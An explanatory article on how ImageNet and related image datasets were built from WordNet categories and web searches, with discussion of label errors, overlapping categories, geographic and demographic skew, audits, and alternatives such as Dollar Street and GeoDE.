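# How ImageNet and other large image datasets were built, labelled, audited and documented

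## What ImageNet is and why its labels matter

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures from the web, each filed under the name of something it shows, such as "strawberry", "container ship" or "Siberian husky". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton University, began building it with colleagues and students in 2007. The team took the category names from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, found pictures for each name through search engines, and paid about 50,000 online workers to remove those that did not fit. Researchers use ImageNet to train and compare image-recognition programs. A smaller set of 1,000 categories, made for a yearly contest, became the field's standard test.

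### Training on labels and scoring against them

A labelled image dataset is a list of pictures, each paired with a label, which is the category name that the dataset's makers treat as the right answer for that picture. A program receives the picture as a grid of pixel values. Those values don't include the English name for the object, so the label supplies it.

Most image-recognition programs of the past decade are neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Timothy B. Lee describes how training works in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The weights start out random. The network takes in a picture and gives a probability for each category. The training procedure adjusts the weights to strengthen the connections that pushed towards the picture's label and weaken those that pushed towards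 other answers. Each change is small, and the procedure repeats over a very large number of examples. If a photograph of a husky is labelled "wolf", the procedure moves the weights towards "wolf", because it has no other information about what the picture shows.

A trained network, or model, may do well on its training pictures because it has memorised them. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled pictures as a test set, run the finished model on them, and count how often its answers match the labels. A benchmark is a dataset split this way, with an agreed scoring method, so that separate groups can compare their models. Moritz Hardt gives the rule in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

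*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the sizes of the three parts of the 1,000-category set. The training set has 1,281,167 images, between 732 and 1,300 per category. The validation set has 50,000, exactly 50 per category, and the test set has 100,000. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and contestants sent their models' answers to a server for marking. The validation labels are public, so anyone can score a model on those images without asking permission. Textbooks describe a validation set as a tool for tuning a model before the final test, but researchers now use this one as the final test. Hardt points out that statisticians would have kept such a set locked away, whereas machine learning researchers put it on the internet.

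### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label appears anywhere among its five most confident guesses. Error is whatever remains up to 100%. A made-up test with four images shows the difference:

| Label | The model's guesses, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
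| strawberry | apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, orange | wrong | right |
| container ship | container ship, dock, pier, crane, lighthouse | right | right |
| banana | banana, lemon, corn, pineapple, squash | right | right |
| Siberian husky | timber wolf, malamute, Arctic fox, Samoyed, coyote | wrong | wrong |

Top-1 accuracy here is 50% (two of four images), and top-5 accuracy is 75% (three of four). Let Cᵢ be the label of image i and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ the five guesses, and let dᵢⱼ be 0 if cᵢⱼ equals Cᵢ and 1 otherwise. The top-5 error over N images is (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ, where the minimum for an image is 0 if any of its five guesses matches the label.

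The strawberry row comes from an example Russakovsky and colleagues use to explain why they allowed five guesses. With more than a million images, they could not afford to have workers name every object in every picture, so each picture has one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, nothing in the image indicates which of the two is the label. With five guesses, a model can name both. The organisers also tried a score that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

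Researchers have since mostly switched to top-1, which depends more on the label. A model that answers "apple" for the strawberry photograph is marked wrong even if the apple is clearly visible. A correct answer is also marked wrong if the label is wrong. If 1% of the validation labels (500 images) were wrong, a model that named the right category every time would score 99%.

### Full ImageNet and ImageNet-1k

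"ImageNet" can refer to two datasets, one ten times the size of the other. Full ImageNet, also known as ImageNet-21K, is the whole collection. ImageNet-1k is the smaller set made for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). In most papers, "ImageNet" refers to ImageNet-1k.

| | Full ImageNet (2011 version) | ImageNet-1k (2012 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
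| Images | 14,197,122 | 1,431,167 |
| Categories of people | 2,832 | 3 |
| Official split | none | training, validation and test |

The organisers took ImageNet-1k's training images from full ImageNet, but collected 150,000 new images for validation and testing by the same procedure. ImageNet-1k is therefore not strictly a subset of full ImageNet.

The row on people matters most for what follows. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a post by members of the ImageNet team, lists the three person categories in ImageNet-1k: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Full ImageNet has 2,832, including "programmer", "philanthropist" and "Bahamian". Critics of how ImageNet classifies people nearly always mean the full collection, so they can be right even when an engineer correctly answers that the standard benchmark, ImageNet-1k, has no such categories. When the team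 announced the removal of most person categories from the full set (ImageNet, 2021), it left the 1,000 contest categories unchanged. Photographs in both sets still show people, because bystanders and owners appear in pictures of dogs and household objects.

### From a Princeton office to the 2012 result

As a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, Li had built Caltech 101, a dataset of about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Her algorithms did better with it, and other researchers began to use it to compare theirs. In January 2007 she joined Princeton as an assistant professor, and was given an office next to that of Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) traces ImageNet to their conversations. WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller had started in 1985,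 arranges English nouns by meaning, in groups of synonyms called synsets. Li used it as the structure for a dataset with up to a thousand pictures of each kind of object, and adapted its name for ImageNet.

Few colleagues saw the point of ImageNet. Algorithms of the time worked with small datasets, and it was unclear whether they could use a large one. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people wondered why collecting data would be interesting. A mentor warned Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's account of her memoir. Labour was the practical obstacle. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks,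 cut that to about two years.

The team presented ImageNet in 2009 at a computer vision conference in Miami, where the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) described a collection of 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories from twelve branches of WordNet, such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. That was about a hundred times as many images as the small, carefully labelled datasets then in use. The team planned to reach about 50 million within two years, but the collection stopped at 14.2 million, less than a third of that.

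Li's team launched the yearly challenge in 2010 to get people to use the data, and ran it until 2017. They modelled it on PASCAL VOC, a European contest that had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The first ImageNet challenge had 1,000 categories and 1.46 million images. Eleven teams entered, and the winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, which fell to 25.8% for the 2011 winner. Both winners used support vector machines, a well-established method, on image features designed by hand.

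In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and brought the error down to 16.4%. Many accounts give 15.3%, which is the error of a version the team also trained on extra images from full ImageNet. The comparison with 2011 is slightly inexact because the organisers had since replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with dog breeds. The gap to the 2012 runner-up is a better measure of the improvement, because both entries faced the same test. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, nearly ten points higher than AlexNet's 16.4%.

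The data was probably necessary for AlexNet's success, but it cannot have been enough by itself, since the contestants of 2010 and 2011 had practically the same amount and improved only a little. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from the networks Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, where a LeCun network of 1998 had 60,000. A model of that size needs a great many examples, and it needed graphics processors to finish training in a reasonable time. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* reports that a Swiss group's network, also trained on graphics processors, won four image-recognition contests in 2011 on smaller datasets, but the field took little notice. In Communications of the ACM, a computer vision researcher who had been one of the sceptics gives much of the credit to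 large labelled datasets such as ImageNet, along with computing power.

The rest of the field switched to deep neural networks almost at once, and they made up the vast majority of entries in 2013. The winning error fell to 11.7% that year, 6.7% in 2014 and about 2.3% in 2017, the last year of the challenge.

### Why the labels still matter

Most researchers still score their models against the 2012 ImageNet labels, even though the contest has ended. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) calls top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet-1k validation set the "single most universally reported metric" in visual recognition, even now that the largest models train on enormous web collections. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom of justifying a new method largely by beating the previous best on a relevant benchmark. Many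 researchers have also used networks trained on ImageNet as the starting point for other recognition tasks, so its labels have shaped systems that nobody tests on ImageNet.

Label quality may matter less than one might think. Hardt observes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models usually does. He cites an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material matched to ImageNet only in size. When the main network designs of the ImageNet years were trained on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, a fair number of wrong labels may do little harm. Volkov and colleagues disagree, arguing that label errors make rankings unstable and so affect which models people choose. Both may be right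 if label errors change the order of models that perform similarly but not of models that perform very differently.

ImageNet's labels matter for more than rankings. The ImageNet team built the dataset when object recognition "barely worked", as ImageNet's 2021 announcement put it, and the problem was to get enough labelled pictures. Once ordinary products used recognition software, people began to ask how the categories described human beings and whose photographs were in the collection.

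Three terms recur in that discussion, and the strawberry photograph can illustrate them. Curation is the set of choices that put the photograph in the dataset: somebody made "strawberry" a category, a search engine returned the picture, and paid workers voted to keep it. An audit is a systematic check of a dataset after its release. Years later, an auditor might check whether "strawberry" is right, whether "apple" should count as well, and whether the person holding the bowl ever agreed to be included. Documentation is the written record that lets a user find out such things without repeating the work. The ImageNet entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online library of datasets, is a short example, written as answers to set questions. According to the entry, the National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo funded the dataset, and the ILSVRC version has recommended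 splits into training and test data.

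## How WordNet set the categories

ImageNet has a "strawberry" category because WordNet has an entry for strawberries. The ImageNet team took its list of categories from WordNet, so what the collection could contain depended on decisions that psychologists and linguists had made about English words.

### Synsets, glosses and the "is a" relation

WordNet's makers were dissatisfied with alphabetical order, which puts words with similar spellings together and scatters words with related meanings. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain in *Introduction to WordNet* that they first wanted a tool for searching an ordinary dictionary by concept. The project grew into a separate dictionary whose entries are meanings.

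The word "board", for example, can mean a piece of wood or a group of people who meet for some purpose, and WordNet has a synset for each: {board, plank} and {board, committee}. The second word is enough for an English speaker to tell which meaning the synset covers. Where English has no suitable synonym, WordNet uses a short definition called a gloss. A third synset for "board" has the gloss "a person's meals, provided regularly for money".

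Miller and colleagues intended these glosses to help readers distinguish a concept they already knew from others, not to teach them unfamiliar concepts. ImageNet's crowd workers had the harder task of deciding from a gloss and a Wikipedia link whether a photograph belonged in a category.

The main link between noun synsets is the "is a" relation. One synset stands below another if English speakers accept the sentence "An x is a kind of y". A maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so a maple is also a plant. A synset normally has only one other directly above it, so the nouns form a tree-shaped hierarchy. WordNet stores other relations separately, including part to whole, for which Miller's *WordNet* (1995) gives the example of a brim and a hat.

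Deng and colleagues illustrate ImageNet's structure with a chain of seven synsets: mammal, placental, carnivore, canine, dog, working dog, husky. Each is a kind of the one before it, so a photograph in the husky category can also serve as a picture of a dog or a mammal without being labelled again. The chains continue up to very general concepts. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) follows "chair" through "seat", "furniture" and "physical object" to "entity", the root of all WordNet's nouns.

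ImageNet identifies each category by its synset's number in WordNet, preceded by "n" for noun. *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) gives the example of bananas, whose identifier is n07753592. The numbers distinguish categories that share a name, such as crane the bird and crane the machine.

### What WordNet offered, and what it lacked

According to Hanna and colleagues, Fellbaum told Li that her own team had wanted to attach one picture to each word in WordNet, under the name ImageNet, but had failed because the task was too large. Li took over the project and its name.

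A large part of WordNet's appeal for Li's team was that it separated the different senses of a word. Some earlier image collections let people type any label. In the ESP game, two online players saw the same picture and tried to enter matching words. If both entered "bank", nothing showed whether they meant a riverside or a financial institution. Players also tended to choose everyday words such as "bird" over narrower ones such as "sparrow" or broader ones such as "vertebrate". WordNet had categories at all these levels, including many narrow ones. Deng and colleagues had pictures for 147 categories of dog, and knew of no other vision dataset with as many.

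The plan was to fill most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 images each. ImageNet eventually filled 21,841, or about 27%, with an average of 650 images each. Lack of time and money may explain part of the shortfall, but some of the nouns were poor candidates from the start. About a fifth of the categories in the 2009 version had very few images. For some, such as "vespertilian bat", the web had few pictures. Others, such as "two-year-old horse", have an exact meaning but are hard to illustrate, because a photograph rarely shows whether a horse is two or three.

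WordNet does not indicate which nouns can be recognised in a photograph. It lists both {board, plank} and {board, committee}, but a plank is easy to recognise, whereas a committee may look like any other group of people at a table. The 2009 version of ImageNet covered mostly animals and solid objects, so the problem was probably worse among the remaining nouns. It was severe in the categories of people, some of which were also offensive.

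*Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification* (2022) argues that linguistic differences between labels do not ensure that people can tell the pictures apart. This can be a problem even for concrete nouns with clearly different meanings. A single label can also cover different objects, as in one of the paper's examples, where two ImageNet images labelled "dulcimer" show different types of instrument.

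### Choosing the 1,000

For the yearly challenge, the organisers needed a smaller list of categories on which each picture could have one right answer, so they included no category that was an ancestor of another in the ImageNet hierarchy. If "husky" was on the list, "dog" could not be, because every photograph of a husky would then have two correct labels. A chosen category could still have subcategories in full ImageNet, which the organisers ignored for the contest.

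Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the list changed. In 2010 the organisers drew categories at random from those that ImageNet had filled so far, then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they introduced a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, so they replaced 321 categories with ones for which ImageNet already had boxes. They dropped "New Zealand beach" because it is hard to say where a beach begins and ends in a picture. ImageNet's page for that year's contest also describes categories from the plant branch as unsuitable.

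In 2012 the organisers introduced 90 dog breeds to test whether programs could make finer distinctions. ImageNet (2012) also announced a separate trial task on more than 100 categories of dog. The full list of categories has not changed since then, and 639 of them date from 2010.

Russakovsky's team counts 120 breeds on the final list. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. On either count, dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the 1,000 categories in the field's standard test. The textbook calls the motive for the exact choice of categories "not entirely clear". The organisers gave a reason for each change, but those reasons concern the contest's tasks in particular years, not what a vision system ought to recognise.

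### Categories that overlap or have the wrong name

The rule on ancestors was meant to prevent overlap, but it was based on positions in WordNet, not on the pictures. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found 151 problematic categories in the list of 1,000 and sorted them into 48 groups. They started from categories where a strong image-recognition model's predictions often differed from the labels, used a program to cluster them, and reviewed the clusters by hand.

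Their simplest case is a pair of near-synonyms on the list, "laptop, laptop computer" and "notebook, notebook computer". WordNet defines the first as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and the second as "a small compact portable computer". People once used "notebook" for slimmer, less powerful machines, but now use the two words interchangeably.

To see how this affects a model, Kisel's team ran OpenCLIP, a freely available program that compares a picture with the text of each category name and picks the closest match. It assigned 35.8% of the training images labelled "laptop" to "laptop" and 44.6% to "notebook". Of those labelled "notebook", it assigned 65.8% to "notebook" and 17.2% to "laptop". The two categories are about the same size, so when OpenCLIP chose one of the pair, it agreed with the label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between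 the two. The researchers suggest either merging the categories or no longer counting a swap between them as an error.

One category can still contain another despite the rule. The list includes "Indian elephant", "African elephant" and "tusker", and an elephant with tusks fits both its species and "tusker". WordNet can't have placed either species below "tusker", or the rule would have excluded one of the categories. WordNet normally gives each synset one parent, so it has no good place for an animal that belongs to two overlapping groups. The same problem affects "bathtub" and "tub, vat", as well as "weasel", whose gloss, "small carnivorous mammal with short legs and elongated body and neck", also describes the mink and the polecat, which have their own categories.

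The rule also allowed an object and its part to be separate categories. The list includes both "space bar" and "computer keyboard", and both "car wheel" and "sports car". A space bar is not a kind of keyboard, so the pair satisfies the rule, but most pictures of a keyboard also show a space bar. Russakovsky and colleagues' statement that the chosen synsets do not overlap is therefore true of the "is a" tree but not of the photographs.

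Several of these overlaps date from the 2011 changes. ImageNet's list of categories kept from 2010 includes the laptop, both elephants, the bathtub and the computer keyboard, but not the notebook, the tusker, the tub or the space bar. Those four must have been added in 2011, because the 2012 changes added only dogs.

"Tiger cat" has a different fault, since its name fits several animals. WordNet defines this synset as "a cat having a striped coat", meaning a house cat. A second WordNet synset with the same name, which is not among the 1,000, covers a wildcat of Central and South America. The list also includes "tabby", with the gloss "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black", and "tiger". Kisel and colleagues found striped house cats, South American wildcats and actual tigers under "tiger cat". OpenCLIP sorted the training images of the three categories as follows:

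| OpenCLIP's choice | Images labelled "tabby" | Images labelled "tiger cat" | Images labelled "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Another category | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

Some of the disagreements in the table are OpenCLIP's mistakes. But its predictions match the label on 99.2% of the images in the "tiger" category, so Kisel's team trusts it on tigers and estimates that tigers make up nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" training images. WordNet had separated the senses of "tiger cat", but this was of little use once the ImageNet team typed the words into a search engine.

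In other categories, the original meaning is missing from all or nearly all of the validation images. WordNet defines "sunglass" as "a convex lens that focuses the rays of the sun", used for lighting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for it show sunglasses, which already had a category. The training images for "canoe" show mainly canoes, along with many kayaks and other boats, but all 50 validation images show kayaks. The synset for the black-footed ferret, a wild species, lists plain "ferret" as a synonym. Only one of its 50 validation images shows the wild species, and most of the others show pet ferrets.

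The neural networks of 2012 learned each category from its pictures and didn't use its name, so a wrong name did them little harm. Names matter for programs such as OpenCLIP that match pictures to text. When Kisel's team replaced "canoe" with "kayak", OpenCLIP's accuracy on that category rose from 48% to 100%. Replacing "sorrel", which in ImageNet is a colour of horse but in ordinary English is more often a plant, with "common sorrel horse" raised accuracy from 0% to 98%. The model and the photographs stayed the same, so the lower scores were due to the wording of the category names. The mix of boats in "canoe" is a problem for any model trained on it, because the training pictures show mostly canoes and the test pictures show kayaks.

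On the validation set, OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on the 151 problematic categories and 86.6% on the rest. Overlap probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the search began with categories that another model classified poorly, and some of those would be hard under any definition.

Better labelling can't fully fix a faulty list of categories. Someone correcting the label on a photograph of a portable computer still has to choose between "laptop" and "notebook", with no good basis for the choice. Volkov and colleagues blame the list for inconsistencies between earlier corrections of ImageNet-1k, which had all kept it. For their own correction, they had annotators study each category's pictures and write a new definition, and sometimes a new name, before labelling anything. However, changing the categories means that new scores can't be compared with ten years of old ones.

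### Criticism of the hierarchy, and the case for it

Other critics dispute that a dictionary's hierarchy can classify the world neutrally. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) studied the main texts on ImageNet's creation and impact to find the assumptions behind it. They identify three themes: accumulating more data, constructing meaning by computation, and making some of the labour invisible. "Sunglass" illustrates the second theme well, because for a model trained on ImageNet the word means whatever pictures the collection procedure put under it, regardless of the dictionary's definition.

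The word "genealogy" in the title refers to a method of tracing how a dataset came about to show that its makers could have chosen differently. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) had proposed this method as a research programme in *Bringing the People Back In*, arguing that critics had looked closely at what datasets contain but much less at their histories and values. The history of the 1,000 categories supports the argument. More than a tenth of the standard test consists of dog breeds because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions in 2012. If they had chosen another subject, the field might have spent a decade on birds or cars. Kisel and colleagues, who stress ImageNet's value, also ask whether the list reflects human experience or that of dog owners. They question the separate category for the iPod, since "music player" would have lasted longer.

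*Lines of Sight* makes the stronger claim that ImageNet took over racist, sexist and homophobic assumptions directly from WordNet. Its evidence comes from the categories of people, and little of it applies to categories such as laptops and canoes, where the problem is imprecision. The essay also rejects the view that more or different data will solve such problems. That objection applies to objects as well as people, since another thousand photographs would do nothing to separate laptops from notebooks.

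The case for WordNet is mainly practical. A handful of researchers could not have defined 21,841 categories in a reasonable time, and a list of their own would have reflected their interests at least as much. WordNet was ready to use, with synonyms already grouped and the different senses of a word already separated.

The organisers did choose a smaller set of categories by hand for a 2013 task in which programs had to find every object in a scene. They started from the 1,000 categories and removed those whose objects filled too much of the picture or that seemed unsuitable, such as "hay" and "barbershop". They merged the remaining 494 into 200, most of them things that people can easily name, so the species of bird all became "bird". Merging removes many pairs of categories that are easily confused, but it also removes the fine distinctions that had attracted the team to WordNet. The 200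 categories are less than 1% of the number in full ImageNet.

WordNet's hierarchy has also been useful to people who distrust its definitions. Volkov and colleagues divided the 1,000 categories among their annotators by grouping categories that shared a parent in the hierarchy, so that whoever labelled one category would probably also see those most easily confused with it.

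## Gathering candidate images by web search

ImageNet's candidate images came from search engines. The crowd workers who checked them could reject pictures but not add any, so the collection could include only the pictures of strawberries, stoves and bridegrooms that the searches had found.

### From one synset to 10,000 candidates

Deng and colleagues sent every synonym in a synset to several image search engines. *Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) lists these as Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's Live Search, Picsearch and Flickr. Each query typically returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images, so the team needed more queries.

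The ImageNet team made some search queries by adding a word to the category's name. The word had to come from a synset higher up in WordNet's hierarchy and also appear in the category's gloss, or definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It didn't search for "whippet carnivore", because "carnivore" is higher up in the hierarchy but isn't in the gloss.

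The team then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages. These are also organised by meaning, so they are less likely than an ordinary dictionary to give the word for the machine when the query is for the bird "crane". Finally, the team removed duplicates within each synset, which left more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average. They did not remove duplicates across synsets at this step, so a photograph returned for both "laptop" and "notebook" could become a candidate for both.

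The team needed so many candidates because only about 10% of search results showed the right thing. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines of the time could not analyse pictures accurately and relied mostly on captions and tags. A photograph captioned "my whippet's new bed" could match a search for "whippet" even if the dog was not in the picture.

The number of candidates needed is the number of good images wanted divided by the share of results that are correct. If 10% are correct, 500 good images require 5,000 candidates, and 1,000 require 10,000. A single search that returned 1,000 results would yield about 100 good images. For the whippet, three English queries and one in each of the other four languages make seven queries. Sending each to five engines would make 35 searches, which at 300 results each would return 10,500 images before duplicates are removed.

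The team collected over 160 million candidate images, or roughly 7,300 for each of the 21,841 categories in the 2011 version. That version contains 14.2 million images, about 9% of the candidates, which is close to the share expected from the estimated search accuracy.

### Where the photographs came from

The ImageNet team wanted varied pictures, and tested for this by averaging all the images in a category into one. If the objects differ in position, angle and background, the average is a grey blur, which compresses into a small file. For the four animals the team compared, ImageNet's averages made smaller files than those from Caltech 101, Li's earlier dataset. Dulhanty and Wong object that this test cannot measure variety in people's age, gender or skin type. It also can't detect that images come from only a few countries, since a thousand American kitchens photographed from different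 angles would also average to grey.

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated the country of origin of ImageNet's pictures from web addresses and accompanying text. The researchers could locate only some of the images, and accepted that some locations would be wrong. About 45% of the located images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, although India and China together had more than a third of the world's population. The researchers did the same for Open Images, a collection of 9 million pictures that Google, their employer, had released in 2016. About 32% of the roughly 2 million images they could locate came from the United States.

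In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) mapped ImageNet photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, using the site's location data. Their maps show few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. Neither estimate covers the whole dataset, but they support the same conclusion with different evidence.

To see whether the skew affected models, Shankar's team used "bridegroom", one of the three person categories in ImageNet-1k. They asked raters in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from a community the raters identified with. A model trained on ImageNet was much less likely to recognise these than the standard test images, and often classified them as chain mail. The test may be missing photographs that classifiers handle badly, because the raters found the pictures through web search, which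 relies partly on image classifiers.

The language of the searches probably contributed to the skew. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures. They criticise datasets for starting from English words, since some languages have words for clothes or household items that English lacks. Translating ImageNet's queries only partly addressed this, because it could bring in a Chinese photograph for an English category but couldn't add a category missing from English WordNet. Dulhanty and Wong note that Chinese was the only query language from outside Western Europe, although a multilingual WordNet covering over 200 languages existed by 2019.

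The ImageNet team did not aim to represent the world's population. Shankar and colleagues call their results a case study in how hard it is to achieve geographical balance, and say that problems may arise when people use a research dataset for other purposes.

### Newer web collections

These estimates describe pictures gathered more than fifteen years ago, but recent collections are also skewed towards rich countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three large datasets of web images paired with English text. For images of 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens and flags, they used a language model and a database of place names to work out which country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The number of images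 for each country closely followed the size of its economy, with a correlation of 0.82 (the maximum is 1).

More than half of the captions gave no location. In the English part of Re-LAION, one of the three datasets, 20% of the captions for flags lacked a location, compared with 83% for kitchens, so the study provides much less information about where the kitchens are.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, examined five such datasets, including two of the same ones, and found less concentration. The top three countries accounted for between 26.8% and 37.6% of the captions they could assign to a country. Their method may explain part of the difference, because they matched captions against a fixed list of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities, which misses a caption that names only a small American town. When Basu's team tested simple matching against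 a much longer list of places, the matching caught only 28% of the locations in real web captions. The two studies also differ on which country comes first in CC12M, a dataset of 12 million images. Nayeem and Rafiei have Iceland narrowly ahead of the United States, while Basu and colleagues have the United States and the United Kingdom at the top. But Nayeem and Rafiei also found a strong correlation with the size of a country's economy, averaging 0.78, so that result doesn't depend on one way of finding places.

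Both studies found that the mix of places in a dataset depends on the language of its captions. South America's share in Re-LAION rises from 1.8% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the United States' share in Wikipedia captions fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. Even in that mix, the world's ten largest economies accounted for 53.5% of the captions with a location. Searching in more languages would therefore probably have made ImageNet more geographically varied, but not balanced.

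A dataset can contain more pictures of one country than another but show less variety among them. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but Basu and colleagues found the pictures of Norway less diverse, with many showing mountains, bridges and scenic views.

### Measuring age and gender with a biased model

Search engines also tend to return stereotyped pictures of people. Dulhanty and Wong tried to measure the effect on ImageNet-1k's training set, where most people appear incidentally. One program found the faces, and a second estimated each person's apparent age and gender. The second program classified 41.62% of the faces as female and only 1.71% as over 60. Men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.11%.

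The gender split was very uneven in some categories. The software classified 94% of the faces in "barracouta", a fish, as male, and 88% of those in "golden retriever" as female. The fish result presumably comes from photos of anglers posing with their catch.

But the measuring program had also learned from photographs and had its own biases. Dulhanty and Wong tested it on a set of politicians' portraits balanced by gender and skin type. It classified every man correctly, but only 83.57% of the women and about 69% of the women with darker skin. A program that mistakes women for men will undercount women, even in a balanced dataset.

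A rough correction shows how much the program's errors could change the estimate. If the program made the same errors on ImageNet as on the portraits, it would classify 83.57% of women correctly and never mistake a man for a woman. The reported share of women, 41.62%, would then imply a true share of 0.4162 / 0.8357 = 49.8%. On another test set, the program classified 94.15% of men and 88.04% of women correctly, and those rates would imply a true share of 43.5%. Nobody knows which error rates apply to ImageNet's faces, so the audit can't establish how large the imbalance is, or even that there is one overall.

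*Large image datasets* (2020) reports a count made with different software, which found 73,746 men and 26,840 women in the training and validation images together. Women make up about 27% of that count, far below Dulhanty and Wong's 42%, so the true share remains uncertain. The two programs' results agreed closely on which categories contain many people (a correlation of 0.97), but much less on their gender (0.72) and age (0.57).

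Dulhanty and Wong acknowledged the bias and offered their figures as a baseline for fairer tools to improve on. When Yang and colleagues on the ImageNet team studied the person categories, they had crowd workers record these attributes instead. They had tried using face detectors to find the people first, but a detector that misses members of one group would distort the count.

### Photographs from people's homes

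Instead of searching the web, dataset builders can visit people's homes or ask people for pictures. Dollar Street began as a website by Anna Rosling Rönnlund of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tries to correct misconceptions about global development. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) quotes her aim: "We want to show how people really live." Photographers visited homes and took pictures of the same everyday things in each, such as beds, stoves and toothbrushes, and the project estimated each household's consumption. The research version has 38,479 images from 63 countries, and the households' monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices.

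The income figures, which web pictures lack, let DeVries and colleagues compare how well recognition systems work on pictures from richer and poorer homes. They ran six systems on an earlier version of the collection, five of them commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. They counted an answer as correct if human judges accepted any of the first five guesses. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points higher for American homes than for those in Somalia or Burkina Faso. The systems suggested various kinds of food for a picture of soap in a Nepalese home.

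The researchers attribute the gaps to skewed locations and English-language searches. That is plausible, but their test could not isolate the cause because they did not know which images the commercial systems were trained on.

Some of the gap may also be due to Dollar Street's labels, which often name an object's purpose. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of charcoal used for cleaning teeth in Malawi, which is labelled "toothpaste". A model that answers "charcoal" has recognised the object but doesn't match the label. Nwatu's team used AI models to name the objects and compare those names with the labels, and found mismatches averaging 38% across topics. Describing objects by what people use them for narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points, though the model then found fewer of the right pictures overall.

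Newer models still do worse on images from poorer homes. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image model from Meta, reports performance 23% lower for the lowest income group than for the highest. The difference between Europe and Africa was over 14%, down from over 17% for the previous version. *STAMP* (2026) found that, on a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street, better models scored higher at all income levels but gained more percentage points on richer homes.

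Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to take new photographs for GeoDE, a dataset for testing object recognition across regions. Through the company Appen, more than 4,500 workers contributed 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six world regions. The researchers asked for clear pictures of single objects, with no people if possible. The workers gave permission for their images to be used in machine learning, and the researchers own the copyright. The stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet, perhaps because people rarely post pictures of ordinary stoves online.

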